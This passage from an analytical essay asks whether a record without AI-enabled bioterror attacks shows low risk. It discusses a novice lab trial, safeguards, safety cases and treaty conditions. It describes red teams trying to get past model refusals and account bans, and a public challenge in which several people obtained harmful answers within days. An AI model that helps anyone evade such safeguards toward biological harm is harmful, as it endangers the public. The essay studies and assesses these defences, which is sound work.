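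The review acknowledges most of the gaps in this evidence. The samples were small, and the same contractor took part in three of the four studies. The review says every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but its table lists the significance of Anthropic's "minor uplift" as unclear. The models it names are from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation or earlier, long out of date by late 2026.

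Olvera's interviews with laboratory specialists suggest a different reason that biological attacks are rare, which is that bioweapons are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating their own side would give the plan away. Someone who wants to kill people will usually do better with a gun or a bomb. Olvera accepts that AI makes some steps towards a bioweapon easier, but AI also makes bombings and cyberattacks easier, so it may not change which weapon attackers choose.

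The specialists she interviewed also disagree widely about how many people could misuse the genetic sequence of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated that between 6,000 and 10,000 people in American universities could do so, and up to three times as many if companies are included. Michael Montague, another biosecurity specialist, started from a larger population but arrived at 40 to 70 because he made stricter assumptions about skill, equipment and the chance of working unnoticed.

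Montague's figure is more reassuring about the present than Sharkey's, but it means AI could cause a larger proportional increase in the number of capable people. If AI gave another 5,000 Americans the same ability, that number would rise about ninetyfold on Montague's estimate and would less than double on Sharkey's.

The main disagreement is about why capable people haven't attacked. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, takes this to mean that having the skill doesn't necessarily make people want to use it. Amodei worries about people who already want to kill but lack the skill. Both accounts predict that attacks would be rare before chatbots, when few people had both the motive and the ability. They differ on what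 happens once AI gives the ability to people who already have the motive, which the record from before chatbots doesn't cover.

### What the laboratory trial found

Experiments can test the ability directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the largest so far, Active Site's trial of 153 novices. Between June and August 2025, participants worked without instruction in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI models. The models ran without the separate programs that normally block dangerous biological requests.

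The two groups had similar completion rates, but only nine people finished, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent against 55), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis devised after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also found that people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

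The trial's organisers had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The real rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result therefore had about a 64 per cent chance if AI doubled the odds and about a 95 per cent chance if it made no difference, so the result favours no difference over a doubling by only about 1.5 to one.

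The trial is much stronger evidence against a large effect. In Righetti's AI scenario, science graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises by ten percentage points. The 95 per cent range for the difference between the trial's groups, calculated from its counts, extends only to an increase of about seven points. Equal success rates fit the counts nearly 40 times better than a ten-point increase does. The trial is therefore good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not raise novices' success rate by as much as Righetti's scenario assumes.

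Whether that still holds depends on why the participants failed. If they lacked manual skill, which comes from practice, a better chatbot might not have helped much. This may be part of the explanation, since both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND and found that the models had often given wrong advice (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). They report that 2026 models advise more accurately. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the 2025 result may already be out of date.

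A model that can give accurate advice may still be of limited help to a novice. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own on SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting, while biology novices using AI models scored 28 per cent. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War bioweapons programmes, told the newspaper that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. This should be less of an obstacle for trained biologists, but the trial included none. It also left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory.

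### Do the safeguards work?

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and ban users who keep making them. If these safeguards worked, we would expect few or no attacks. We would expect the same if hardly anyone were trying, or if the models weren't good enough to help. The table gives an invented example of each situation, all with a rate of one attack every 200 years.

| | Few willing attackers | AI that helps very little | Effective safeguards |
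|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt would succeed without safeguards | 10% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share of successful attacks that safeguards prevent | None | None | 95% |
| Attacks a year | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Chance of four quiet years | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Attacks a year if the safeguards were removed | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

Four years without an attack are equally likely under each explanation, so they can't help us choose between them. The choice matters because, as the last row shows, removing the safeguards would change nothing in the first two cases but would make attacks 20 times as frequent in the third.

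Even the companies can be unsure which case they are in. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's statement that it was adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action". This was a sensible response to the uncertainty, but it means that a lack of attacks with that model might have had little to do with the protections.

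Open-weight models may help show whether safeguards explain the absence of attacks. A company can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers, so if safeguards were the only thing stopping determined attackers, those attackers should turn to open models. If none of them succeeded with open models either, there would have to be another obstacle. For now this evidence is weak, because we can infer little about any rate near 1 per cent from a four-year record, and the best open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones.

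*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist for developers who want to show that a model can't help with cyberattacks. One item is whether they have looked for other interpretations of evidence that seems to support their claim. A developer who cited the lack of attacks would have to rule out at least two other interpretations.

### What a safety case uses instead

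A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI company whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The company has to show that the model, with its safeguards, adds less than a stated amount of expected harm. The argument does not use the absence of attacks as evidence.

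Specialists first write a set of requests that a would-be attacker might make. The company then pays a "red team", people whose job is to get round the safeguards, and records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. Tests of account bans add the time an attacker would lose by being caught. The result is an estimate of how much work the safeguards create for someone seeking help.

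The company next has to estimate how many people would give up because of that extra work. Righetti's figures on persistence, for example, imply that only half of those who keep going for three months carry on for six. If an attack took three months with an unrestricted model, and getting round the safeguards added another three, half of those who would have finished would drop out. The company can then find the uplift by comparing the remaining risk with the risk if it had never released the model.

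Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep searching for weaknesses after release, including on black markets and social media, and they want the company to fix problems or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the limit. In their example, the company allows itself a month to respond, so its forecasts have to look at least a month ahead.

This approach works only if the red team is at least as good as real attackers at evading safeguards, the chosen requests resemble theirs, and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The estimate of how many people would try still comes largely from expert judgement. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it would not show that a model is safe in the hands of a trained biologist or a well-funded group. But other researchers can test several of these assumptions without waiting for an attack.

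A test in which no safeguard fails can also mislead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test of safeguards in which nobody obtained harmful answers to all ten test requests in a combined 3,000 hours of trying. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Inferring from the first result that the safeguards were secure would have been a small-scale argument from silence, though one the developers could check quickly.

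### Can governments relax restrictions?

Finke mainly asks how a treaty limiting AI should end. He imagines an agreement that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and asks what should have to happen before governments raise the cap. One possible condition he considers is a lack of AI-related incidents, which he calls "weak evidence" for relaxing the limit because it's unclear whether AI would remain safe without the limit.

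Suppose a treaty restricts AI, and the chance of an attack under it is 0.3 per cent a year. The chance of five years without an attack is then 98.5 per cent, whether the annual risk without the treaty would be 0.3 per cent or 30 per cent. A record of no attacks is therefore evidence about the danger under the restrictions, and governments would need a separate reason to think the danger without them is similar.

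Five years without a mass-casualty attack would be a poor measure even of the danger under the treaty. Finke rates the absence of incidents as "medium" for accuracy, which seems too high if the incidents are mass-casualty attacks.

Governments could count smaller AI-related incidents instead of mass-casualty attacks. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. With numbers that large, a fall of a fifth in one year would be unlikely to be chance, though it could reflect a change in reporting. But a government can't assume that fewer cases of fraud mean less danger of a deliberate epidemic, since the people and the obstacles involved are different.

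Investigators may also disagree about whether an AI system or its user was responsible for an incident, and anyone who wanted to keep the treaty in force could cause one on purpose. Finke recommends that the treaty run for five years while a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing it, including preparations against catastrophic misuse. Those conditions would be harder to verify than a count of incidents, but they would address the danger that would exist without the cap.

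Similar reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to adopt restrictions in the first place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the AI company Cohere's policy of focusing on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". If "observable" means that an attack has already happened, a company could follow this rule for decades without noticing a risk of 1 per cent a year. Cohere argues more convincingly in the same document that research on biological risk often ignores the steps after gaining information and doesn't systematically compare AI with the internet, but better experiments can address both problems.

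The weakness of the record doesn't justify every restriction either. In the forum debate *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, one participant pointed out that the internet also made terrorism easier, yet many people would think heavy restrictions on it for that reason were disproportionate. Another replied that governments have to act under uncertainty and could regulate temporarily while researchers ran better tests. That reply is only convincing if researchers run the tests and the results can loosen the rules as well as tighten them.

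### Another quiet year or another experiment

In the earlier example of a gamma prior with a mean of 1.5 per cent a year, a fifth year without an attack would lower the expected rate only from 1.34 to 1.30 per cent.

An experiment can change the estimate much more, as Active Site's trial did for the forecasters who followed it. A successful attack on a company's safeguards could change it even more. In the table's third case, if a red team showed that the safeguards were easy to evade, the expected rate could rise within days from 0.005 to as much as 0.1 attacks a year.

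Active Site's eight-week trial also distinguished between two hypotheses much faster than an absence of epidemics could. Its results favoured no effect over a ten-point increase by nearly 40 to one. We would need almost 390 years without an epidemic to favour Righetti's baseline risk over his AI scenario equally strongly. The two comparisons aren't quite equivalent, because laboratory success is only one part of his scenario.

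Larger trials could also detect smaller effects. If about 7 per cent of people again succeeded without AI, a trial with about 320 people in each group, roughly four times the size of the first, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hindustan Times reported that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026, and that four more capable models had come out in the six months it took to publish the first results. Researchers will therefore have to repeat such trials as the models change.
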